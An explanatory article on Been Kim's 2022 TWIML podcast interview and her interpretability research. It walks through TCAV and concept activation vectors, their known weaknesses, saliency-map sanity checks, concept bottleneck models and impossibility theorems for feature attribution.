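# Been Kim's TWIML AI Podcast interview on TCAV and understanding neural networks

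## The episode and the background to it

"Studying Machine Intelligence", episode 571 of the TWIML AI Podcast, came out on 9 May 2022. Sam Charrington hosts the podcast, an interview series on machine learning. His guest was Been Kim, then a staff research scientist at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Kim works on interpretability, research that aims to make the workings and decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people.

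The episode was part of TWIML's coverage of the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large annual machine-learning conference where Kim had just given an invited keynote. According to TWIML AI's *Studying Machine Intelligence with Been Kim* (2022), the conversation opened with the state of interpretability as a field and its best current techniques, then turned to the talk. Charrington and Kim discussed how Gestalt principles, which describe how people see separate parts as a whole, appear in neural networks, and why Kim speaks of a "language" between people and machines rather than a set of principles or a foundational understanding. The recording runs 52 minutes and 43 seconds in TWIML AI's feed.

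The episode centres on the keynote. Kim's best-known method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), measures how often a network's score for a class such as "zebra" rises when its internal activations move towards a human concept such as "striped". The TCAV paper is sixth of the eleven in the episode's resource list. Four others also deal with concepts, and three with saliency maps and other existing explanation tools. The remaining three cover Gestalt effects in networks, advice from unreliable decision aids, and the chess program AlphaZero. This account of the interview relies on TWIML AI's description and resource list, and takes Kim's arguments from her papers, articles and other talks.

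### Kim's work

Kim studied mechanical engineering at Seoul National University, according to the host of her Stanford lecture *Model Interpretability & Editing* (2023). She worked as a software engineer at MathWorks before her doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Julie Shah was her adviser. In *Interactive and interpretable machine learning models for human machine collaboration*, Kim (2015) built three systems for experts in other fields who know little about machine learning. The first inferred a team's agreed plan from a structured record of its meeting, with 86% accuracy on average. The second sorted data into groups that were meant to make sense to people. In experiments with human subjects, it produced a statistically significant gain in interpretability without sorting the data any worse. The third let users see the model's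 internal state and give it feedback, and Kim applied it to grouping programming assignments so that teachers could grade them faster.

According to the speaker's note for her Microsoft Research talk on her thesis, Kim went from MIT to the Allen Institute for AI, with an affiliated post at the University of Washington. She then moved to Google Brain. In 2017 she and Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard wrote *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* and turned it into a conference tutorial. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) borrowed an example from 1990s medicine. Researchers had built models to predict patients' probability of death, and one rule they found in the data was that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia. This was because doctors considered asthmatic patients to be at high risk and treated them aggressively, and the records reflected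 the effect of that treatment. Anyone who used such a model to decide who needed care least would have picked the wrong people. Someone had to look at what the model had learned to catch the problem, because the rule holds in the hospitals' records and testing accuracy on more of them would not have revealed it.

TCAV followed within the year, in a paper by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and it travelled well outside the field. Kim lists a UNESCO Netexplo award, a place in Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, and a presentation by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in the keynote of the company's 2019 developer conference. (That is evidence of attention. Whether the method works is a matter for experiments.)

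Kim is now a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a magazine article of 30 November 2026, also places her there and reports that she has shifted her work towards teaching people some of what a network has learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) continues the language idea from the keynote by proposing new words for concepts that people and machines do not yet share.

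### The keynote

Three years before the podcast, in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019), Kim divided interpretability into two branches. In the first, researchers study a neural network by running experiments on it to learn in detail how it behaves. In the second, which she called interpretability for responsible AI, they seek only enough understanding to use the tool safely. She compared this to using a chainsaw, saying that she does not fully understand how one works but, with a manual that tells her how not to cut her finger, would still choose it over a handsaw. She said then that she had mostly worked on the second branch.

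In the abstract of her 2022 ICLR keynote, "Beyond interpretability: developing a language to shape our relationships with AI", Kim argues that tools for producing explanations are only part of the job, and that researchers also need to study AI systems as scientific objects, both in isolation and together with people. She argues that this study would provide principles for the tools and is necessary to advance people's working relationship with AI. The ultimate goal is an imperfect but useful language that would let people learn from AI and would shape both them and future systems.

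An experiment that Kim described in the talk gives the clearest example of what studying machines "with humans" might mean. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), participants played a computer game as a chef in a busy kitchen, preparing meals as fast as they could. Some got no advice from the machine, some got a bare instruction, such as to chop tomatoes, and others got the instruction tied to a goal, such as chopping tomatoes for the pasta sauce. The researchers then made some of the advice wrong, or "noisy". Noise did more damage to the bare instructions, while advice tied to a goal still helped. When players had advice only while learning the game, noisy advice with a goal worked as well as perfect advice with a goal.

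A kitchen game is an easy setting for testing this, since players can see for themselves whether the sauce needs tomatoes. Still, the result is the kind of principle called for in the abstract. It concerns the form an explanation should take, and a designer could apply it without a tool whose explanations are always right.

The talk also covered networks studied on their own: whether an image network completes a triangle when only its corners are visible, and how AlphaZero picks up chess ideas as it trains. It discussed TCAV as a way to look for a human idea inside a network.

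### Inside a zebra classifier

A neural network that sorts photographs by the animal in them receives each photograph as a grid of numbers. A photograph 200 pixels wide and 200 high, with a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, has 120,000 numbers, and each one is an input feature.

The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each made up of small units. A typical unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Its output goes to the next layer. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by going through many labelled photographs and adjusting the weights a little at a time so that the correct label scores higher. Nobody writes a rule about stripes, so if the network responds to them, it is because doing so helped it label the training photographs.

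A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. A layer with $m$ units turns a photograph into $m$ numbers, which form a vector, or a point in a space of $m$ dimensions. Kim and colleagues write this vector as $f_l(x)$, for layer $l$ and input $x$. Photographs with similar activations lie near each other in this space. TCAV depends on the directions in which a photograph would have to move to become more like some other group of photographs.

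The final layer gives each class a raw score, called a logit and written $h_k(x)$ for class $k$. Suppose there are only three classes, and our photograph gets 5 for zebra, 3 for horse and 1 for tiger. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number $e$ to each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. This gives about 87% for zebra and 12% for horse.

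When a network labels an image "zebra", anyone with access to the network can print out every weight and activation behind that label. Kim told Quanta Magazine that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, regards these models as already very interpretable for that reason. She answered that this suits computers, but that people describe a dog by saying it has puffy hair, not by listing the colour values of pixels 100 to 200.

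A more useful thing to compute is the gradient. Pick a pixel, raise its value very slightly, and see what happens to the zebra logit. If an increase of 0.01 moves the logit from 5.00 to 5.02, the score is rising at a rate of 2 per unit of that pixel. This rate is the derivative

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

where $x_{a,b}$ is the pixel at position $(a,b)$. The gradient is the full list of these derivatives, one for each input number. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them, so there is no need to change 120,000 values one by one.

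Feature attribution methods give each input feature a number meant to show its importance to a prediction. The gradient is the simplest source of such numbers. A saliency map shows the numbers for an image as a picture. In the basic version, a pixel is brighter on the map when its derivative is larger. For our photograph, one might hope to see the zebra's flank bright and the grass dark.

"Importance" is ambiguous here. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, adds up weighted features, and people often read a feature's weight as its importance. That weight is also the derivative of the score with respect to the feature, and it is the same for every input. In a deep network, the derivative changes from one photograph to the next and describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the zebra score rises as the stripes get bolder and then levels off. For a photograph with very bold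 stripes, the derivative is close to zero, yet the score would fall sharply if someone painted out the stripes. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is at one point, which is related to what produced the score but not the same.

Even when a saliency map correctly highlights the flank, the viewer has to guess which property of the flank counted: its stripes, its strong black-and-white contrast, the animal's outline or the texture of short hair. Kim and colleagues describe this difficulty in terms of two vector spaces. The model's state is described in a space $E_m$, whose basic directions correspond to data such as pixels and activations. People work in another space, $E_h$, whose directions correspond to concepts they understand. An interpretation is a function $g: E_m \to E_h$, which need not be perfect and cannot cover every human concept. A saliency map is expressed in pixels,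 so the viewer has to supply the concepts.

### One picture or the whole class, a new model or a finished one

A saliency map explains a network's output for a single image, so researchers call it a local explanation. Kim and colleagues ask the reader to imagine the maps for two pictures of cats, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. Neither map shows how important ears are to the network's classification of cats in general. To judge that, a person has to go through the pictures one at a time and form an impression. Local methods can even produce contradictory explanations for two members of the same class. Viewers also can't choose a concept to ask about, because they have no control over which concepts the maps pick up.

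A global explanation covers a whole class. TCAV aims at explanations of this kind, such as "For most zebra photographs, more stripes would raise the zebra score." They suit an engineer or a regulator who wants to know what a model tends to rely on. They are less useful to a patient who wants to know why the software flagged her scan, because a pattern that holds for most of a class may not hold for her scan.

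Researchers can address explanation when they choose a model or after it is built. The first approach is to use only models that are interpretable from the outset, such as a short list of rules or a system that works by comparison with typical cases, so that the explanation is part of the model. Kim's doctoral work took this approach, and she returned to it in 2020 as a co-author of *Concept Bottleneck Models*, which describes networks with human concepts built in. The second approach, post hoc explanation, is the attempt to work out what a finished model does. Kim and Doshi-Velez, in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, list the two as separate ways of holding AI systems to account, alongside others such as testing a system's performance before and after it reaches the market.

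With TCAV, Kim chose to explain finished models because organisations were already using them for important purposes. She told Quanta Magazine that there were "a lot of them at Google", and wished good luck to anyone hoping to persuade the owners to replace a working model with a more interpretable one. This is a strong argument for having post hoc methods, but it has no bearing on whether their explanations are true. When a model is itself a list of rules, the rules show how it makes decisions, but a post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure and can look perfectly sensible while being wrong about the model. Kim and colleagues name this as one of the main challenges of the approach. One remedy they describe is to change the input in the way the explanation suggests and check whether the network's output changes. They class TCAV as a method of this type, in which the change is towards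 a concept chosen by a person.

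## How TCAV measures a concept's influence

To use TCAV on the zebra classifier, an analyst first collects a set of pictures of striped things, such as shirts, curtains and wallpaper, and a second set of random photographs. The striped pictures can come from outside the training data, and the network doesn't need a label for "striped". Neither set has to be large. For a test on the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used a search engine to collect 30 pictures of each concept.

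The analyst then picks a layer, runs both folders through the network and records each picture's activations there as a point. A linear classifier, which can only draw a flat boundary, learns to separate the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side. Kim and colleagues write it $v_C^l$, for concept $C$ and layer $l$, and scale it to length 1.

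Zebras come in only now. For each zebra photograph, the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra logit, this time with respect to the layer's activations instead of the pixels, and takes its dot product with the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the score for class $k$. The result, $S$, is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the photograph's activations take a very small step towards "striped". A negative $S$ means that the step lowers the score. The TCAV score is the share of the photographs in the class, $X_k$, for which $S$ is positive:

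$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

In an invented example, a layer has only two units, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8) and there are five zebra photographs. For the first photograph, $S$ is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | $S$ | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, -0.2) | 0.14 | yes |
| 3 | (-1.0, 0.5) | -0.2 | no |
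| 4 | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.84 | yes |
| 5 | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.32 | yes |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. This means that a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score for 80% of the photographs, not that stripes supply 80% of the zebra score. The size of the increase doesn't affect the TCAV score. If the fourth $S$ were 84 instead of 0.84, the TCAV score would still be 0.8, but if the second were -0.01 instead of 0.14, it would fall to 0.6. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the size of $S$ into account, but they count signs because the result is easy to interpret for a whole class.

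Any two sets of pictures will produce a CAV, even two random ones. To screen out meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, and discard the result if it doesn't. In GoogLeNet, a widely used image network, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.

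The test is weaker than one might expect from 500 runs. If the scores typically vary by 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 would pass easily, so a concept can pass without having a consistent effect across the class. Also, only the random photographs change between runs. Every run uses the same folder of striped images, so adding runs can't show whether those images were a poor choice.

Relative TCAV is a variant for similar concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, whose CAVs often point in similar directions. The analyst replaces the random folder with pictures of the other concept. To compare stripes with dots and mesh, for example, the second folder holds dotted and meshed pictures. A high score then means that stripes, as opposed to dots or mesh, push the network towards "zebra". Kim and colleagues used this version in many of their experiments.

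### Evidence from the original experiments

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were expected, such as the relevance of red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. Others pointed to biases. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network was trained to label people by gender or race. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. This matched an earlier finding that pictures generated to show what a network associates with dumbbells included an arm holding one.

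TCAV's agreement with common sense is only weak evidence that it works, because a method that repeated what people associate with zebras would agree too. The caption experiment is better evidence. Kim and colleagues built a dataset of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written in it, and trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. Kim and colleagues then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the picture.

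For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture concept rose with it. The setting is simple and the ground truth approximate, but the experimenters could measure what the networks used without relying on TCAV.

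They then showed saliency maps from the same experiment to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each task, a participant saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. Participants correctly identified which mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The result counts against saliency maps more than it supports TCAV, since nobody asked the participants to interpret TCAV scores.

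The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from level 0 (none) to level 4. At level 4, the concepts doctors use for diagnosis had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At level 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level also scored fairly high. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, so the odd score matched a known error. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to put less weight on these aneurysms at level 1, but TCAV offers no way to do that.

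### How much depends on the examples

Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim (not Been Kim) and colleagues at Princeton University tested how CAVs change when the concept pictures come from a different dataset. For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), they computed CAVs for 32 concepts in one network, first with pictures from the ADE20k dataset and then with pictures from the Pascal dataset. They compared the two CAVs for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The average similarity was about 0.08, and for "rock" it was slightly below zero.

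Both sets of vectors could be used to identify their concepts reasonably well. Two analysts could therefore each build a "rock" direction that works, but the directions could have almost nothing in common and produce different TCAV scores for the same network. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. This should help, but it limits the freedom to define a concept with whatever pictures are available, which was one of TCAV's attractions.

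The choice of random examples also makes the results vary. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random examples. The TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way. For some photographs, $S$ is so close to zero that a slight change in the CAV flips its sign, and the score counts every positive $S$ equally, however small. A user might get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau advise splitting the random examples over many runs of modest size and averaging the scores, much as Kim and colleagues did.

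In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) prefer to change the score itself by replacing its yes-or-no vote with a graded one. An $S$ far from zero counts as nearly 0 or 1, and an $S$ near zero counts as about a half. All the examples can then go into one well-estimated CAV. In their mathematical model, a version of this score with the same average as the many-run method has about a third less variance. Averaging over runs still makes sense when the original score is needed for comparison with older results. For new work, the graded vote looks better because it removes the cause of the instability.

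### One direction, one layer

TCAV assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction in a layer. Kim and colleagues cited earlier work that found meaningful directions with simple linear classifiers, but not every concept is guaranteed to have one. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tried to build CAVs for the clinical features that dermatologists use, in a network that detects melanoma. When the linear classifiers had to separate pictures of a feature from random pictures, they were right only 50% to 65% of the time, where 50% is guessing. Replacing the random pictures with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. For rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which have nothing to do with the disease, accuracy was 80% to 90%. A TCAV score means very little if the classifier can barely detect the concept,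 so the classifier's accuracy is the first thing to check.

Wenkmann and Garreau list several successors to TCAV that don't assume a concept corresponds to a single direction. One of them, Concept Activation Regions, represents a concept as a region of the activation space and can handle curved boundaries.

The choice of layer also affects the result. Nicolson and colleagues made an artificial dataset of coloured, textured shapes so that they knew which features defined each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although the classifiers could detect shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, stripes raised the score for tigers at a late layer and made no clear difference at earlier ones. Total disagreement between layers occurred in only about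 2% of the cases measured in that network.

*GCAV* (2025) addresses this with a global vector for each concept and reports scores that vary less between layers. This is an improvement only if the variation was noise. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers hold different parts of a concept, in which case averaging would hide real differences between them. They recommend computing CAVs at several layers and examining how the results differ.

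### When two concepts travel together

Nicolson and colleagues also trained a network on a version of their dataset in which triangles were the only red shapes. They then ran TCAV on the class "striped triangles", which did not depend on colour. Stripes and triangles scored high, as they should, but so did red. The network was probably not using red, because it had classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, whatever their colour. Red scored high because its vector also encoded "triangle".

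Goyal, Feder and colleagues, including Kim, give an even starker example in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using pictures in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Changing only a bar's colour did not change the network's answer, yet TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

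The derivative in TCAV correctly describes how a small step along the vector changes the network's score, but the vector's label can be wrong. If most green bars in the examples are also vertical, the vector from red to green also points partly from horizontal to vertical, and a network that responds to orientation can appear to respond to color. The "female" score for aprons could have the same problem, since pictures of women and pictures of men may also differ in clothing and setting. Like the pixel gradient, $S$ only describes the effect of very small changes.

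Goyal and colleagues proposed to measure the effect of the concept directly. The causal concept effect is the average difference in the network's output between pictures with the concept and the same pictures without it:

$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the network's output for image $I$, and $do$ means setting the concept $C_0$ to present (1) or absent (0) while leaving everything else unchanged. This is simple with coloured bars but difficult with photographs. Testing whether gender affects a "doctor" classifier, for example, would require pictures of male doctors and matching pictures of female doctors with the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues used a generative model to make approximate pairs, but that model learns from the same kind of data and may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle.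 The causal effect that CaCE estimates is the better thing to measure, but TCAV is much easier to run.

Brown and Kvinge (2022) found in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that people can also manipulate TCAV scores on purpose.

### Finding concepts and building them in

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method meant to remove this limit. ACE cuts the pictures of a class into segments, groups the segments that produce similar activations, and computes a TCAV score for each group. For "basketball", the most important group was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. (The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked.) When 30 people tried to pick the odd one out of six segments, they were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups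 and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. With ACE, the analyst doesn't have to choose the concepts, but they are still ranked by TCAV score, so correlated concepts can make the results misleading, as they can with TCAV.

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) also finds concepts without examples from the user. The method uses the classifier's output to train an image generator that produces series of pictures, each showing one quality growing stronger. For a melanoma classifier, one series might give a mole an increasingly jagged border, while another might add surgical markings, which would expose a classifier that relies on them. Viewers can see what changes, but they again have to name it themselves.

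In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Yeh, Kim and colleagues warn that even ten concepts with high TCAV scores may be quite insufficient to explain a network's behaviour, and they define a completeness score to measure how sufficient a set of concepts is. They pass only the concept information from a layer to the rest of the network and measure the resulting accuracy. They then subtract the accuracy of guessing from both this figure and the full network's accuracy, and divide the first result by the second. If guessing gives 10% accuracy, the full network 90% and the concepts alone 50%, completeness is 40/80, or 0.5.

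Their extreme case is a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of features is present. Someone who knows all the features except one can only guess the answer, so that list has a completeness of zero. A derivative at a single point is a poor guide to such a model because each feature's effect depends on all the others.

The designer of a concept bottleneck model chooses the concepts before training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train a network to predict human concepts from the input, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. Their model for knee X-rays used ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Its average error in grading arthritis was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.44 for a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model was wrong 20% of the time, compared with 17.5%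 for the standard network.

In return for the small loss on birds, people can correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a "bone spur" is really a flaw in the image can change that one value and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing two predicted concepts with the true ones, the error on knees fell to about 0.3. This kind of correction is close to what the doctor in the retinopathy study had wanted, but it requires someone to label the concepts in the training data.

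Even here, a number labeled "bone spur" may predict that concept well but also carry other information about the X-ray, which the final step can use. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a "minimal" version in which the concept must also predict the number, to remove the extra information.

### Concept vectors now

Researchers still use CAVs for image networks. *ConEx* (2026), for example, builds saliency maps around them. Instead of training a linear classifier, it computes each CAV by subtracting the average activations for pictures without the concept from the average for pictures with it. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend this method for getting a stable vector, and cite a measurement that it is about 46 times faster. Nicolson and colleagues document many ways CAVs can mislead, but do not advise giving them up. That seems right, provided that researchers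 treat a TCAV score as a hypothesis about a network and test it by changing the pictures and checking whether the network's answers change.

The same subtraction is now a common way to find concepts in language models, with sentences or stories in place of pictures. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) computes one direction for "valid" and another for "plausible". *From Stories to Features* (2026) does this for 1,036 concepts, using pairs of stories in which one expresses the concept and the other its opposite. TCAV is only one precursor of this work, which goes back at least to arithmetic on word vectors in 2013. *From Stories to Features* also cites evidence that such vectors can detect concepts and change a model's output better than sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labelled examples. It adds that a single vector may represent a concept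 only coarsely.

With language models, researchers often go further than TCAV's derivative by using steering, which means adding the vector to the activations while the model is running and checking whether the text changes. They do this because a linear classifier can find features that do not affect the model's output, according to *Line of Sight* (2025). Steering intervenes on the model, so it answers part of the causal objection to TCAV, although *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) says it is unclear exactly why it works. Steering does not solve the problem of the red triangles. If the examples of honest writing also happen to be formal, adding the "honesty" vector may make the text more formal too.

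## Why explanation tools mislead, and the case for studying networks scientifically

Kim helped build the kind of tool she later criticised. She co-authored SmoothGrad, a 2017 method that makes a saliency map less speckled by averaging the maps of many slightly noisy copies of a picture. A year later, she and her colleagues asked whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested the maps in two ways. First, they drew Inception V3's maps for a photograph of a bird, then replaced the network's weights with random numbers, block by block, starting at the output. This eventually erased everything the network had learned, so a map that explained that learning should have changed beyond recognition. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks on them until the networks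 gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those pictures. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, and so did GradCAM, which produces a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank picture and the real one, the bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The values' signs no longer matched those in the original map, but a viewer would hardly notice.

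This happens partly because Integrated Gradients multiplies its total for each pixel by the pixel's difference from the blank picture. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, that difference is zero everywhere except on the digit, so the digit's shape appears in the map even if the gradients are random. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and got pictures very similar to some of the saliency maps.

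In a December 2023 talk, *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), Kim showed two such maps, one from a trained network and the other from a random network. She then told the audience that she had swapped them and nobody had noticed. She called the two kinds "virtually indistinguishable", which is true for some methods but not for the plain gradient or GradCAM.

Yona and colleagues objected that the tests' results depend on the pictures used, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). Guided Backpropagation passed when they combined pictures so that several objects, or parts of objects, appeared together. With only one object in view, two very different networks may produce similar maps because there is little else to highlight. This makes the original failure weaker evidence against the method, but it doesn't help someone who has an ordinary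 photograph of one bird.

### Faults planted on purpose

A method can pass these checks and still not help find what is wrong with a network. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted four kinds of fault and looked for signs of them in the maps.

One fault was a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. The researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network had clearly learned to use the backgrounds, because it gave empty ones the matching animal's label 97% of the time. The maps highlighted the backgrounds, and their similarity to the map expected from such a network was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical.

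The other faults were harder to detect from the maps. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods again did not reveal random weights in the upper layers. For pictures unlike anything in the training data, such as clothes shown to a network trained on digits, many maps looked reasonable even though their pixel rankings had almost nothing in common with those from a suitable network.

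In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, the network's labels and one type of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. For the network that relied on backgrounds, the median rating was 2 with the gradient or SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants noticed that the map highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the network anyway. They rejected the other faulty networks more firmly, mainly because the labels were wrong, which people who know dogs can see without a map. Adebayo and colleagues left open whether people would rely on the labels in a subject they know nothing about.

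The researchers also knew to look for the background fault. An engineer checking a hospital's network may have no idea what spurious signals it has learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class of the training pictures. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal.

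When the researchers used X-rays with the tag, the maps from the faulty network highlighted it. To imitate an engineer who doesn't suspect a tag, they then used X-rays without one and compared the maps from faulty and normal networks. For three of the four methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps differed. But an engineer wouldn't have a normal network to compare with, and a map of an X-ray without the tag can't highlight it. The maps also often highlighted the tag when the network wasn't using it.

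TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, but missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly, so TCAV can confirm a flaw only if someone already suspects it.

A study with 200 people gave a similar result. Participants who weren't warned about spurious signals gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 out of 5 when shown any of the three kinds of explanation, and 4 when shown none. The explanations made them a little warier, but not enough to reject the network. Among participants who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposes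 a way to compare types of explanation on this task.

### A proof about SHAP and Integrated Gradients

These experiments could not rule out that the popular methods work well elsewhere. In December 2022, seven months after the podcast, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which Kim co-authored, proved a limit on a family of these methods. The family includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which uses an idea from game theory to divide a model's output among its features.

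The theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data or a black image:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$ and $X$ is drawn from the baseline. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Both properties sound desirable.

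Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and gives a 20% chance of approval at the baseline income and 50% at the applicant's. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference, 0.3. But the curve between those two incomes can have any shape, and it may be rising, flat or falling at the applicant's income, so she can't tell from the attribution whether earning slightly more would help. An attribution of zero means only that the two outputs are equal, and the model may still be very sensitive to income. The same argument extends to models with many features by linearity.

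Bilodeau and colleagues state the problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with a feature near $x$, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees the attributions and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the chance of keeping it when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true, both for the model on which the user's rule does worst. For any rule based on a complete and linear method,

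$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which reaches this limit. A perfect test would score 1 on both. The proof constructs two models that have the same attribution but behave differently near $x$, in the way the user wants to detect. It requires a class of models flexible enough to contain both, as neural networks easily are, and a baseline that includes values outside the region of interest. It doesn't apply to models known to be linear, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

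A worst-case result might not matter much if real networks rarely came close to the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

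People do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which researchers took SHAP-type values near zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the survival comparison.

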